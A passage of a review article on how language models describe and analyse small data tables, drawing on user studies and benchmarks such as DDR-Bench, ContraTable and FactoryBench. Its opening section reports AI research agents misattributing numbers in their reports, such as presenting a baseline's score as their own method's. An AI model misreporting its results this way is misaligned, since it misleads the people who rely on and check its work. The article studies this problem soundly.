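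Of the 256 numbers, 45 were not results and were excluded. Of the other 211, 158 came from the source that the paper described, and 53 did not and were therefore unsupported. Six of those 53 were missing from the files. The other 47 were misattributed, meaning that they were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Easily traced numbers were overrepresented in the sample. After a correction for this, roughly a quarter to a third of all results were unsupported, and 81% of those unsupported results were misattributed.

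One paper gave 0.045 as the error of a new method, but in the files this number was a standard deviation recorded for another run. A second paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was the duration of a step, 1.57 seconds.

Misattributed numbers are harder to spot than invented ones because a search of the files will usually find them. Between 87% and 95% of the unsupported figures passed such a search. Many misattributed numbers also look plausible because they come from real calculations and have a realistic size and number of decimals. To notice the error, a reader must know which experiment produced the number and what it measured. A second model can miss the error too. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the surrounding text and the three best matches from the files,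 it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers.

Searching a large file for a number may not even reveal that the number was invented. When the researchers changed numbers slightly to make them certainly wrong, a search still found a match for 88% of them. Small tables have a similar problem, because their values often fall within a narrow range. The hot sauce ratings run from 3.0 to 4.3, which allows 14 values with one decimal place, eight of which occur in the table. A rating invented at random within that range would match one of the sauces more than half of the time. If a model writes that Garlic scored 3.5, which is Classic red's rating, a search for "3.5" will seem to confirm it, though with only eight rows, looking up the right cell takes seconds.

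The 81% figure comes from a single benchmark. Its agents could draw on thousands of saved results, whereas a model with one small table has fewer numbers to confuse. The two people who labelled the numbers belonged to the research team. The six missing numbers may not have been invented, because an agent could have calculated them without saving them.

An automatic checker, designed to accept a number only if its context matched, confirmed 76% of the figures from OpenAI's astra-6, but between 8% and 17% of those from each of seven other agents. The checker missed about two-thirds of the numbers that people could trace, so not all the unconfirmed figures were wrong.

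### Whether business users catch the errors

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether users notice such errors. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Of the 26 professionals for whom Virk and Liu report usage, 18 said that they analysed data with tools like ChatGPT every day or week.

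The test used a small table with 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for a hypothetical television company. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B answered eight business questions about it, such as why sales peaked on certain dates, and every answer had at least one flaw. The participants read a plain-language explanation of the method and results but did not see the code.

Virk and Liu did a lot to make the participants sceptical. A note on each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions.

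Participants could have spotted many of the flaws without knowing statistics. In one task, the model had to optimise a price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. Most missed that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored seasonality. They were better at spotting incorrect statements than missing elements, so people may also miss the main fault in trend claims based on a snapshot table, which is that the table lacks needed information.

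Dividing each explanation into steps helped people notice the simplest flaw, the problem with the price. In Virk and Liu's follow-up with 18 people and new answers from the model, eight of nine participants noticed it when they saw the steps alone, but only four of nine did when each step also listed alternative methods. On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, so it is unclear whether listing alternatives helps overall.

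Both surveys had too few participants to give a reliable detection rate. Every answer was flawed, so the surveys also cannot show how often people would reject a sound analysis. A brewer might well notice a strange claim about her own beers more quickly than these participants did with an invented company. But the test was easier than normal use in one way, because Virk and Liu had corrected the explanations to match the code, and a chatbot's user can't be sure that they match.

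In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Yun, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked 16 product managers to propose improvements to an app, using an AI tool called Yodeai to analyse 132 customer reviews and 12 interview transcripts. The managers could verify the tool's output, but the researchers still identified overreliance as a problem. The managers were playing a role and had only 25 minutes, so the study cannot show how carefully they would check an analysis of their own product.

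## Benchmarks of describing data and finding insights

The trials described so far each cover a few dozen answers at most, usually from one or two models. Benchmarks give many models the same tasks and score the answers by a fixed rule. In some, the model has to describe the data it is given, while in others it gets a database and has to work out what is worth reporting. A producer who pastes in a table and asks for the trends needs the model to do both.

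### Marking errors phrase by phrase

A description of data has no single correct wording. Error-span annotation is more informative than a mark out of ten for the whole text because it shows what is wrong. A person or another model compares the text with the data, marks each faulty phrase and assigns it a category.

Song and colleagues use four categories. *Incorrect* and *misleading* phrases correspond to the contradicted and misleading claims described earlier. A phrase is *not checkable* if the data neither confirm nor contradict it, and *other* covers repetition, irrelevant remarks and bad style. In their example, the data give only an actor's occupation and date of birth, so the description of her as "popular" is not checkable. In the hot sauce example, the sentence "Fruit sauces averaged 4.1 and appeal to younger buyers" would be marked incorrect for the figure, because the average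 is 3.9, and not checkable for the remark about younger buyers.

"Not checkable" is the category closest to a generic claim, but it also covers invented details, such as a launch date that nobody supplied.

In an early study that Song and colleagues build on, Kasner and Dušek (2024) found at least one factual error in 76% to 86% of the texts that open models with 7 billion parameters wrote from data. A year later, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 texts from four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and two small ones, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3.5 3.8B. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports of about five sentences. The prompt told the models not to fabricate anything that was not in the data. Paid annotators who had passed a qualifying test still marked an average of 2.5 phrases per text as errors, and found no errors in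 only 28.8% of the texts.

That figure is not a rate of factual errors, since it includes repetition and awkward phrasing. The annotators' marks are also unreliable. When the researchers rechecked 108 of them, they judged 49 correct and 31 plainly wrong. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but put it in the wrong category. Language models did about as well as the paid annotators, with 52 correct marks out of 108. OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60 per thousand texts, while the annotators cost about $500. A second model is therefore a cheap way to find doubtful phrases, but a person has to check what it marks.

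The guidelines also told annotators to ignore subjective statements, such as calling a phone "lightweight". The count therefore leaves out much of the filler in product analysis, such as "an approachable, refreshing range".

### Larger models make fewer mistakes but still add claims

Song and colleagues (2026) report results separately for each category. They had models describe 500 sets of data: encyclopaedia facts, ice hockey results, weather forecasts, phone specifications and dated statistics such as vaccination rates. GPT-5.1 then marked the errors in the descriptions. The table gives the average number of errors per text for models without special training for the task.

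| Model | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

GPT-4.1 made 91% fewer incorrect statements than the smallest model but only 11% fewer uncheckable ones, and it made more uncheckable statements than either mid-sized model. Uncheckable statements were 23% of the smallest model's errors and 69% of GPT-4.1's. If the same holds for product tables, a producer who switches from a small model to a large one will see far fewer wrong numbers but about as many claims that go beyond the data. Those claims will also be harder to notice because more of the text around them will be correct.

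GPT-4.1 did worst on the phone specifications, the domain closest to a product list, with 1.05 errors per text. Song and colleagues suggest that models have already learned a lot about consumer devices in training.

The figure of 0.47 is somewhat uncertain because it depends on a single judge. On 240 texts from other models, GPT-5.1 marked 80 phrases as not checkable and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 25. Their counts of incorrect facts were closer, at 284 and 371. Three researchers who marked the same texts by hand agreed about as well on uncheckable claims as on incorrect ones (0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They hardly agreed on misleading phrases (0.03), so the rates in that column are unreliable.

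Training can reduce uncheckable claims. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 40,000 sets of facts, each with a human-written description that kept to them, and its uncheckable claims fell from 0.35 to 0.08 per text. The same training made the 1.7B model worse, with 0.70 uncheckable claims per text. Training the 1.7B model on descriptions that the fine-tuned 32B model had written for the five domains lowered that rate to 0.05, but the smaller model still made 0.90 incorrect statements per text. Misreading data and adding to it therefore seem to be separate faults.

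### Describing short series

*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models describe change over time. Its 1,746 test series come from sources that include farm productivity, food supply, shop sales and road injuries. Many are as short as a producer's own records. The farm series average 7.5 values, the online gift shop series 8.1 and the food supply series 5.5. Each model had to write a caption for a series, given its numbers, a line chart and some background such as the units and the place.

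One of the scores checks the statistics that a caption mentions, allowing an error of 5%, and does not penalize captions for leaving statistics out. LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads text and images, got 79% of maximum values, 61% of minimum values and 49% of averages right. GPT-5.1 got essentially all maximum and minimum values and 93% of averages right. Gemini 3 Flash got about 99% or more of maximum and minimum values and 97% of averages right. Models built for time series did worse than these general models. ChatTS 14B, for example, got only 70% of maximum values right.

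Standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread, look like a weak point even for the newer models. GPT-5.1 got 52% right and Gemini 3 Flash 72%. Some of the answers marked wrong may not be real errors. Statisticians use two formulas for the standard deviation, one dividing by the number of values and the other by one less. With ten values or fewer, the results differ by more than 5%, so a model that used the other formula correctly would be marked wrong.

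Models can easily correct their errors in averages by using code. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that wrote a Python program to produce its caption got 98.5% of averages right, while one with 7 billion parameters that wrote its caption directly got 49.6%. The difference in model size means this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of code.

The captions that Zhou and colleagues print contain errors that these scores partly miss. LLaVA 1.6 described an index of farm inputs in El Salvador from 2009 to 2018 as showing a "general upward trend", with a slight dip in 2016 and a peak of 102.48 in 2018. The peak value is right, but the index reached it in 2017 and then declined, and the dip was in 2014. The researchers also fault the model for writing that the index "increased steadily", which the dip would contradict. Those words do not appear in the caption they print. As with the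 misattributed results in the previous section, a search for 102.48 would find the number but would not show that the year is wrong.

Models may misdate values because they lose their place in a sequence. In a separate multiple-choice test, Zhou and colleagues gave models a list of values and the date of the first one, then asked for the value at a later date. With just six values, GPT-5.1 chose correctly 46.7% of the time. The test had only 75 questions, and they were unusually hard because the researchers had removed those that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, could answer. Even so, the result is a good reason to date every row instead of pasting in a bare list of figures.

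Another caption went from describing the data to making a generic claim. The data were an index of Malawi's farm productivity from 2008 to 2017, with the country's own 2015 level set to 100. LLaVA 1.6's caption ended with the claim that productivity appeared low compared with "global or regional norms", suggesting a need for "economic development and productivity enhancement strategies". The series has no figures for other countries, and an index of this kind could not show that Malawi's productivity is low, because any country's index would be 100 in 2015.

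Further training on sample captions removed the policy advice but introduced a different error. The retrained model compared the period with a "historical mean" of 94.84, but the reference caption gives 61.88. Zhou and colleagues explain that the training captions often contain such statistics, so a model scores better in training by guessing one than by leaving it out. A model can therefore learn to include the statistics that data summaries usually contain, even when it can't derive them from the data.

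When the researchers removed the charts, most captions were about as good as before, so a producer who has the numbers gains little by also pasting in a graph.

### Finding insights without a question

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth finding, whereas the tests above all specified what to describe. Its benchmark, DDR-Bench, uses three databases: hospital records, data from wearable sensors, and the accounts of listed American companies. The model investigates one patient, wearer or company at a time, 291 in all.

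1. The model receives a short instruction that names the case, such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048", and a brief description of the available tables. It gets no question.
2. It writes a database query or a Python program, reads the result and decides what to look at next. There is no limit on the number of rounds.
3. After each round, it writes down what it has learned.
4. When it decides that it has seen enough, it stops and writes a final report.
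5. GPT-5 mini compares the findings with a checklist of facts about the case and counts how many they support.

The checklists hold 2,058 facts. Most come from text that the model never sees, such as doctors' notes and the written parts of annual reports. The facts for the wearable data come from surveys of the wearers' wellbeing. More than fifty experts helped confirm that a model could work out each fact from the data it did see. Compared with human verdicts, GPT-5 mini's scored about 90% on a measure that combines missed and false matches.

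Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had the best average score, 47.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 came second with 38.8%, followed by GLM-4.6 (37.5%) and GPT-5.2 (37.1%). Gemini 3 Flash scored 30.7%. These models date from late 2025, and labs have released much stronger ones since, so the scores don't show the current limit.

They also involve a much harder search than a small table requires. The hospital database alone has over 200 million records in 29 tables. Liu and colleagues examined 206 missed facts by hand and attributed 58% of them to insufficient exploration, meaning that the model had not looked in the right place or closely enough. A model can read all eight rows of the sauce table at once, so most of these failures would not occur there.

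Some models reported simple statistics without drawing any conclusion from them. Some mistook a downward trend for an upward one. The stronger models often made assumptions or causal claims that the data did not support, which the researchers call over-reasoning. The results for GPT-4.1 showed the same problem.

Final reports often left out facts that the model had already found. On the company accounts, Claude's notes from the individual rounds supported 77.6% of the checklist facts, but its final reports supported only 60.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share fell from 60.1% to 38.2%, although GPT-5.1's final reports did better than its notes. Someone who reads only the closing summary of an analysis may therefore miss correct findings that appear earlier in it.

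Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher on average when Liu and colleagues turned each checklist fact into a question. Its average score rose from 32.6% to 43.2%, and its score on the company accounts rose from 45.6% to 70.6%, but its score on the wearable data fell slightly. Some of the gain probably comes from the questions indicating which facts would be scored. But a producer usually has specific questions too, and asking "Do the fruit sauces score higher than the tomato ones?" should work better than asking "What are the trends?"

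### True statements that the data did not supply

A model can also produce a correct finding from memory, which would inflate its score. Liu and colleagues checked for this separately. They sampled 1,850 insights from ten models and compared each with everything the model had seen, including its instructions, its own reasoning and the results of its queries. They counted the insights containing a correct fact that nobody could infer from that material.

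| Model | Checklist score (%) | Company accounts (%) | Wearable data (%) | Hospital records (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 | 4.98 | 1.11 | 6.15 | 4.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 5.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| GLM-4.6 | 37.5 | 3.33 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2 | 36.4 | 5.56 | 5.71 | 0 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.6 | 0.93 | 0 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
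| MiniMax-M2 | 32.3 | 7.69 | 0 | 9.09 | 5.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.7 | 1.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 7.95 | 3.85 | 5.26 | 5.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 2.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

The last four columns give the share of insights with such a fact. The rates are low. Liu and colleagues write that the rate was zero for most models and below 5% for the rest, but in their own figures no model had a rate of zero on all three databases, and two averaged more than 5%.

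The differences between models are less certain. The 1,850 insights are spread over ten models and three databases, so each rate is based on about 60 insights on average, and some probably on fewer. GPT-5.2's rate of 2.86%, for example, matches one case in 35.

On the company accounts, models often explained a change in the figures by a real event, such as an acquisition, that was not in the data. On the hospital records, some queries returned only part of a patient's medication list, and models added other drugs that doctors commonly give for the same condition. Similarly, a model might tell a drinks producer that "sales rose in June because of the warm weather" when the table has no weather data.

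### Why the beer summaries look so much worse

These low rates seem to conflict with GPT-4.1's rate of about one uncheckable claim for every two texts, and with the beer festival study, in which all five trend summaries contained a claim about change that the list could not support.

The results differ partly because DDR-Bench gives a rate per insight, while the other two results are per text. If a description makes eight claims, GPT-4.1's 0.47 per text comes to about 6% of claims, close to the highest averages in the table. Conversely, an analysis with twenty insights at Claude's rate of 4.08% has a 57% chance of containing at least one unsupported fact, if the cases are independent. At Gemini 3 Flash's rate, the chance is about 12%.

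Liu and colleagues also used a narrower definition, counting only statements that were true. Gemma's "many hazy IPAs" in the beer study would not count, because the list shows it is false. An unsupported claim about growth would count only if the person checking knew it was correct. These rates exclude the over-reasoning and reversed trends, which appear in the analysis of missed facts, so the share of insights with any unsupported claim must be higher.

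The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models explain the remaining gap. Most of the beer models had three or four billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues argue that larger models more reliably follow instructions to stick to the data. But Claude had the third-highest rate of unsupported facts despite having the best checklist score, and GPT-4.1 added nearly as many uncheckable claims as a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

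DDR-Bench's instruction to stick to patterns in the data cannot be the whole explanation. The beer prompt and the prompt that Kasner and colleagues used contained similar rules, and neither prevented errors. An instruction may work better when the task gives the model a way to follow it.

The database tools could ensure that a model always has something definite to report, because in DDR-Bench it writes each insight straight after reading a query result. A model that writes a 120-word summary from a list has to fill the space with whatever it has noticed. This explanation is plausible but untested, because every model in the benchmark had the tools. The tools can also cause the problem, as the incomplete medication lists show.

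Liu and colleagues also rewrote the column names, which should make it harder for a model to recognise a dataset it saw in training. The rates still suggest that familiarity matters. Averaged over the ten models, they were 4.0% for company accounts, 2.6% for hospital records and 1.2% for wearable data. Models have read far more about listed companies than about an anonymous person's step counts. If so, a beer list is especially risky, because a model already associates every style name on it with a story about the market. The next section covers tables that contradict common knowledge, which test this more directly.

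The request probably matters most. DDR-Bench never requires something that the data cannot show. Its databases are rich and the model chooses its own topics, so the model can drop any line of inquiry that yields nothing. The beer prompt required recent trends from a list without dates. One could help test this explanation by giving the same strong model the beer list twice, asking once for "recent consumer trends" and once for "what this list shows", and counting the unsupported claims in each answer.

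### What the scores leave out

None of these benchmarks measures everything a producer would want to know about an answer. Suppose a checklist for the sauce table has four facts and two models each find three of them, but one model also adds five remarks about what younger consumers want. A checklist score like that of DDR-Bench would give both models 75%, because the extra remarks don't affect it.

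| Test | Effect of a missed finding | Effect of an unsupported extra |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | None on the error count | Counts as an error |
| Kasner and colleagues | None | Counts as an error, unless it is subjective |
| CaTS-Bench, check of statistics | None | Counts only if it is a wrong statistic |
| DDR-Bench, checklist score | Lowers the score | None |

Counting errors has the opposite problem, because a text that says almost nothing will contain almost no errors. Song and colleagues checked for this by having two models rate how much of the important content each text covered. Their retrained small model made fewer errors than the untrained version and also covered more, so it had not improved merely by saying less.

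Liu and colleagues recognised that their checklists could not include every good insight, so they also used GPT-5 mini to compare pairs of models on the insights that matched no checklist item and judge which model's were more useful. The resulting ranking was close to the one from the checklists, which suggests that the checklists do not penalise models for finding other insights. But GPT-5 mini was judging usefulness, and a claim can sound useful without any support. For example, "Younger customers are moving towards fruit" could seem more useful to a sauce maker than an accurate count of her tomato sauces, even if her data did not support it.

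## Experiments with tables that contradict common knowledge

In DDR-Bench, models added the most outside facts when they analysed listed companies, a subject probably covered heavily in their training data. Researchers can test the influence of such prior knowledge directly by changing the input data to contradict it and checking which one the answer matches.

### How training competes with the table

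A language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the prompt and the patterns it learned in training. Suppose an answer about the hot sauce table has reached the words "Consumers are increasingly drawn to". If many articles about hot sauce continue with "sweet and spicy", the model is likely to do so too, possibly even if the fruit sauces have the lowest ratings in the table. A reader can't tell from the wording whether the phrase came from the table or from the training data.

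In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) measured how often 31 open-weight models answered from memory when the prompt contradicted it. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the remembered answer to 30% of the questions about capitals, 58% of those about official languages and 7% of those about company headquarters. Larger models relied on memory more, partly because smaller ones often hadn't learned the facts. The wording of the question also had a large effect, changing the rate by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

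A model may be especially likely to fail to use a surprising value when it appears among familiar ones. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted true statements about other capitals between a false statement about one capital and the question, models from the older Pythia family generally became less likely to give the false answer. One unexpected row among many ordinary ones in a product table could similarly have less influence on a model's answer.

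Recent models defer to the prompt much more when the conflict is this simple. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a single sentence that contradicted a fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answer in the conversation, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and all five models were more likely to keep well-known facts than obscure ones. A producer who asks a chatbot about the market before pasting in her table may therefore reduce the table's influence on the answer.

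The same models' responses also depended on the instructions in the prompt. They nearly always followed the false sentence when instructed to rely only on the document, but did so between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when instructed to use their own knowledge. With a request such as "What are the trends in hot sauce?", the model has to infer whether the user wants an answer from the document or from its own knowledge.

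### Altered football tables

Researchers can't tell from ordinary accuracy scores whether a model read a table or recalled the answer from memory. If a table gives Madrid as the capital of Spain and a model answers "Madrid", it may have read the cell or ignored the table. Researchers can separate the two with a counterfactual table, whose values they have changed to conflict with familiar facts, because a model that relies on memory will then answer incorrectly.

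Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, used this method to build ContraTable, a benchmark based on a database of football players, clubs, countries and transfers. They reassigned real values, such as capitals, stadiums and players' citizenship, to the wrong entries, and slightly shifted heights and dates of birth. They changed related fields, such as a country's name and its code, together, and left transfer and match records unchanged.

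The benchmark has 214 questions, each in one version for the original database and one for the altered database. They fall into three levels:

- Level 1 (61 questions) needs one row of one table, for example to work out a player's age from a date of birth.
- Level 2 (79 questions) needs a link between tables, such as from a club to its country.
- Level 3 (74 questions) requires the model to work out which rows matter, for example by finding a player's latest transfer before a certain date, and then to count or compare.

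The prompt told the models to use only the supplied tables and to give a short answer with a brief explanation. It always included the rows needed for the answer, along with some irrelevant ones, and did not state whether the data were altered. A program calculated the correct answers. GPT-4o then judged each response as a whole, because a correct "yes" can come with reasoning that contradicts the table. Wang and Liu checked GPT-4o's judgements by hand and revised its instructions several times before settling on the version used for the final results.

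| Model | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Overall drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 72.2 | 59.5 → 44.6 | 12.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 91.8 → 86.9 | 74.7 → 43.0 | 45.9 → 33.8 | 17.3 |
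| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 → 68.9 | 78.5 → 35.4 | 40.5 → 31.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 → 65.6 | 63.3 → 34.2 | 43.2 → 35.1 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8 → 57.4 | 30.4 → 16.5 | 29.7 → 28.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.9 → 34.4 | 10.1 → 7.6 | 28.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 18.0 → 1.6 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.2 |

The arrows run from accuracy on the original tables to accuracy on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-Mini read single cells perfectly in both, but its accuracy on the altered tables was 10.1 points lower at Level 2 and 18.9 points lower at Level 3. Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, report a similar result for questions that take several steps, which models often answered using only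 what they had learned in training.

The pattern is less regular than that conclusion implies. GPT-5.4-Mini is the only one of the ten models whose accuracy drop grew at every level. Six others had their largest drop at Level 2. Many of them already had low accuracy on the original Level 3 questions, so they had less to lose. Some Level 3 questions may also have depended mostly on transfer records, which had not changed. Gemini's Level 3 drop is only four questions out of 74, which could be due to chance.

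A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that the model recalled the real-world answer, since it could have made some other mistake. Wang and Liu read the explanations for changed answers and found that many referred to real-world knowledge, but they haven't yet counted how often the wrong answers match the original database. They also haven't tested what the models answer without a table.

The models also had to answer without running code, though a database query would have returned the altered values correctly. Neither of the two commercial models was its maker's most capable, so the results are weak evidence of how frontier models would perform.

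### Why a weak model can have a small drop

Overall accuracy fell by similar amounts for Gemini (3.7 points) and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (4.2 points), which has had no training in following instructions. Llama's drop was small only because it answered few questions correctly to begin with. It went from 11 correct answers to 2, a loss of 82%, while Gemini went from 205 to 197, a loss of 4%.

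GPT-5.4-Mini and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both lost 22 correct answers, but this was 11% of GPT-5.4-Mini's total and 24% of Llama's.

Guessing can hide the effect as well. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did much better on the original questions at Level 3 (28.4%) than at Level 2 (10.1%), although Level 3 is meant to be harder, possibly because more of the Level 3 questions had yes-or-no answers. A model that guesses "yes" will be right about as often on the altered tables, so its score barely changes. The drop in score is therefore most informative for models that do well on the original data.

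### Agents that run code

Code makes it easier to read the data correctly, but a model still has to base its answer on the result. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this with agents on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made three edited versions of each dataset. The first had only harmless changes, such as a different row order, the second lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and the third contained evidence that supported a different option. They recalculated a statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked.

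One question was which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The usual answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li swapped its values with those of another gene, PAX7, in every cell, so the data supported PAX7. Only 5 of 16 runs switched to PAX7. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed it was missing but still chose it, calling it "the only option left".

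Across 18 questions, three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. They gave the same answer after a harmless edit 98% of the time, but followed reversed evidence in only 61% of runs. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of the three on the original data but followed the reversed evidence most often, in 72% of runs, compared with 59% for Opus 5.5 and 52% for Sonnet 5.

In most of the runs where the model kept the answer from common knowledge, it never mentioned that the data contradicted it, so a user would not have known about the conflict. A biologist might still have good reason to distrust data that contradict a well-established fact.

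On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently already analyse the data, but familiar gene names had made them less likely to follow it.

### Replacing measurements with noise

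A different way to test for reading is to destroy the information in the data and see whether the score falls. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about sensor readings from industrial robots, includes such a check on 400 questions. It keeps the first value of each measured series and builds the rest by adding a random step each time:

v′₀ = v₀, and v′ₜ₊₁ = v′ₜ + a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

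The questions, answer options and official answers stay the same, so a model's score should drop if it had been using the measurements and stay about the same if it had been relying on the wording.

| Model | Level 1: current state | Level 2: effect of an event | Level 3: what would have happened | Level 4: diagnosis and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −12.7 → −8.7 | 2.1 → 4.5 | 8.6 → −5.6 | 0.5 → 0.0 |
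| DeepSeek V3.1 | −15.7 → −16.5 | −1.7 → −5.1 | 5.3 → −2.8 | 3.5 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 → 3.5 | 7.2 → −4.8 | 12.6 → −2.6 | 7.6 → 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −1.2 → 2.5 | −0.7 → −1.6 | 17.9 → −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

On the first three levels, a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. All four models lost 8 to 18 points at Level 3, which is good evidence that they had been using the measurements there.

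The flat scores at Level 1 are harder to interpret. *FactoryBench* attributes them to clues in the questions and to labels that the noise did not replace. But no model had scored above 2.8 on the original data, so the scores had little room to fall. As with the weak models on the football tables, a small change may only mean that the model couldn't do the task to begin with.

GPT-5.1's score at Level 4 fell from 7.6 to 0 when noise replaced the measurements. It had earned nearly all of its original points by correctly reporting that a healthy robot had no fault. Given noise, it reported faults, which counted as wrong answers. The drop shows that GPT-5.1 used the measurements, but its new answers were arguably sensible, because random noise doesn't look like data from a healthy robot.

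### From single answers to trend summaries

The results are hard to apply to trend summaries because most of these questions have one right answer, whereas a model asked for trends can choose what to write about.

A producer's table is safer than the football tables in one respect. A model may have learned a famous player's birthplace in training, but not how eight tasters rated a small company's mango sauce, so it is less likely to replace a rating in the table with one it has learned. The greater risk is that it will make a general statement about fruit sauces instead of using the ratings, because its prior knowledge is about the type of product.

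A generic claim is also harder to catch than a remembered answer. On an altered football table, a remembered answer is wrong and lowers the score. But a summary that says sweet and spicy sauces are gaining popularity does not contradict the sauce table, whether or not the ratings change. A model could therefore get a perfect score on ContraTable and still fill its summaries with generic claims.

One type of open-ended question in *FactoryBench* gives some idea of how this happens. It asked how to improve a robot's performance, and the correct answer usually identified one wrong setting, such as a payload of 0 kg when the robot was carrying 1.5 kg. GPT-5.1 typically responded with 8 to 12 suggestions that would suit almost any robot, such as reducing acceleration or lowering the speed. "Offer more fruity flavours" would be similarly general advice for a sauce maker. GPT-5.1 earned full marks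 on one question out of 143, and the other five models in the main evaluation earned full marks on none.

In one free-text example, Zhou and colleagues withheld the numbers for an index of farm inputs in El Salvador and left the model only the line chart. The model wrote in its caption that the index had reached 90.5 in 2009 and jumped to 105 in 2014. Neither value was in the chart, and the index dipped in 2014. The caption still read like a description of data, so fluent detail does not show that a model had the figures.

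### Swapping labels and shuffling columns

The same methods could test trend summaries directly, although no published study appears to have done so with a small product table. The tester gives a model several versions of one table with the same request and compares the claims in its answers. The tester has to work out beforehand which claims each change should affect.

| Version of the sauce table | What should happen to the claims |
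|---|---|
| Same data, rows in a different order | They stay the same |
| Mango and Green swap ratings, as do Pineapple and Extra hot | "Fruit scores higher" becomes "tomato scores higher" |
| All ratings in random order | Claims that link ratings to base or price change with each shuffle |
| Names and bases replaced by codes | Differences between groups remain, but remarks about fruit disappear |

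In the swapped version, the fruit sauces average 3.2 and the tomato sauces 3.7, which reverses the original result. If the model still writes that tasters prefer fruit, the claim came from somewhere other than the ratings. A simpler test would be to remove the two hazy IPAs from the beer festival list, along with the example "many IPAs" from the prompt, and see whether Gemma still reports "many" hazy IPAs.

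An altered table must not contain contradictions or clues that it was changed. If a tester relabels Mango as a tomato sauce but keeps its name, the model may reasonably treat the label as a mistake. ContraTable avoids some of these problems by changing linked fields together. Zhang and Li also had to clean hidden file information, because one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored inside the data.

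The reordered version is necessary because even a change that shouldn't matter can alter the answer. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. Renaming the variables, such as from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed the size of its average error by up to 82%. In one setting with ten examples, reversing their order changed it by 34%. A swap is therefore informative only if it changes the claims more than reordering the rows or repeating the same request does.

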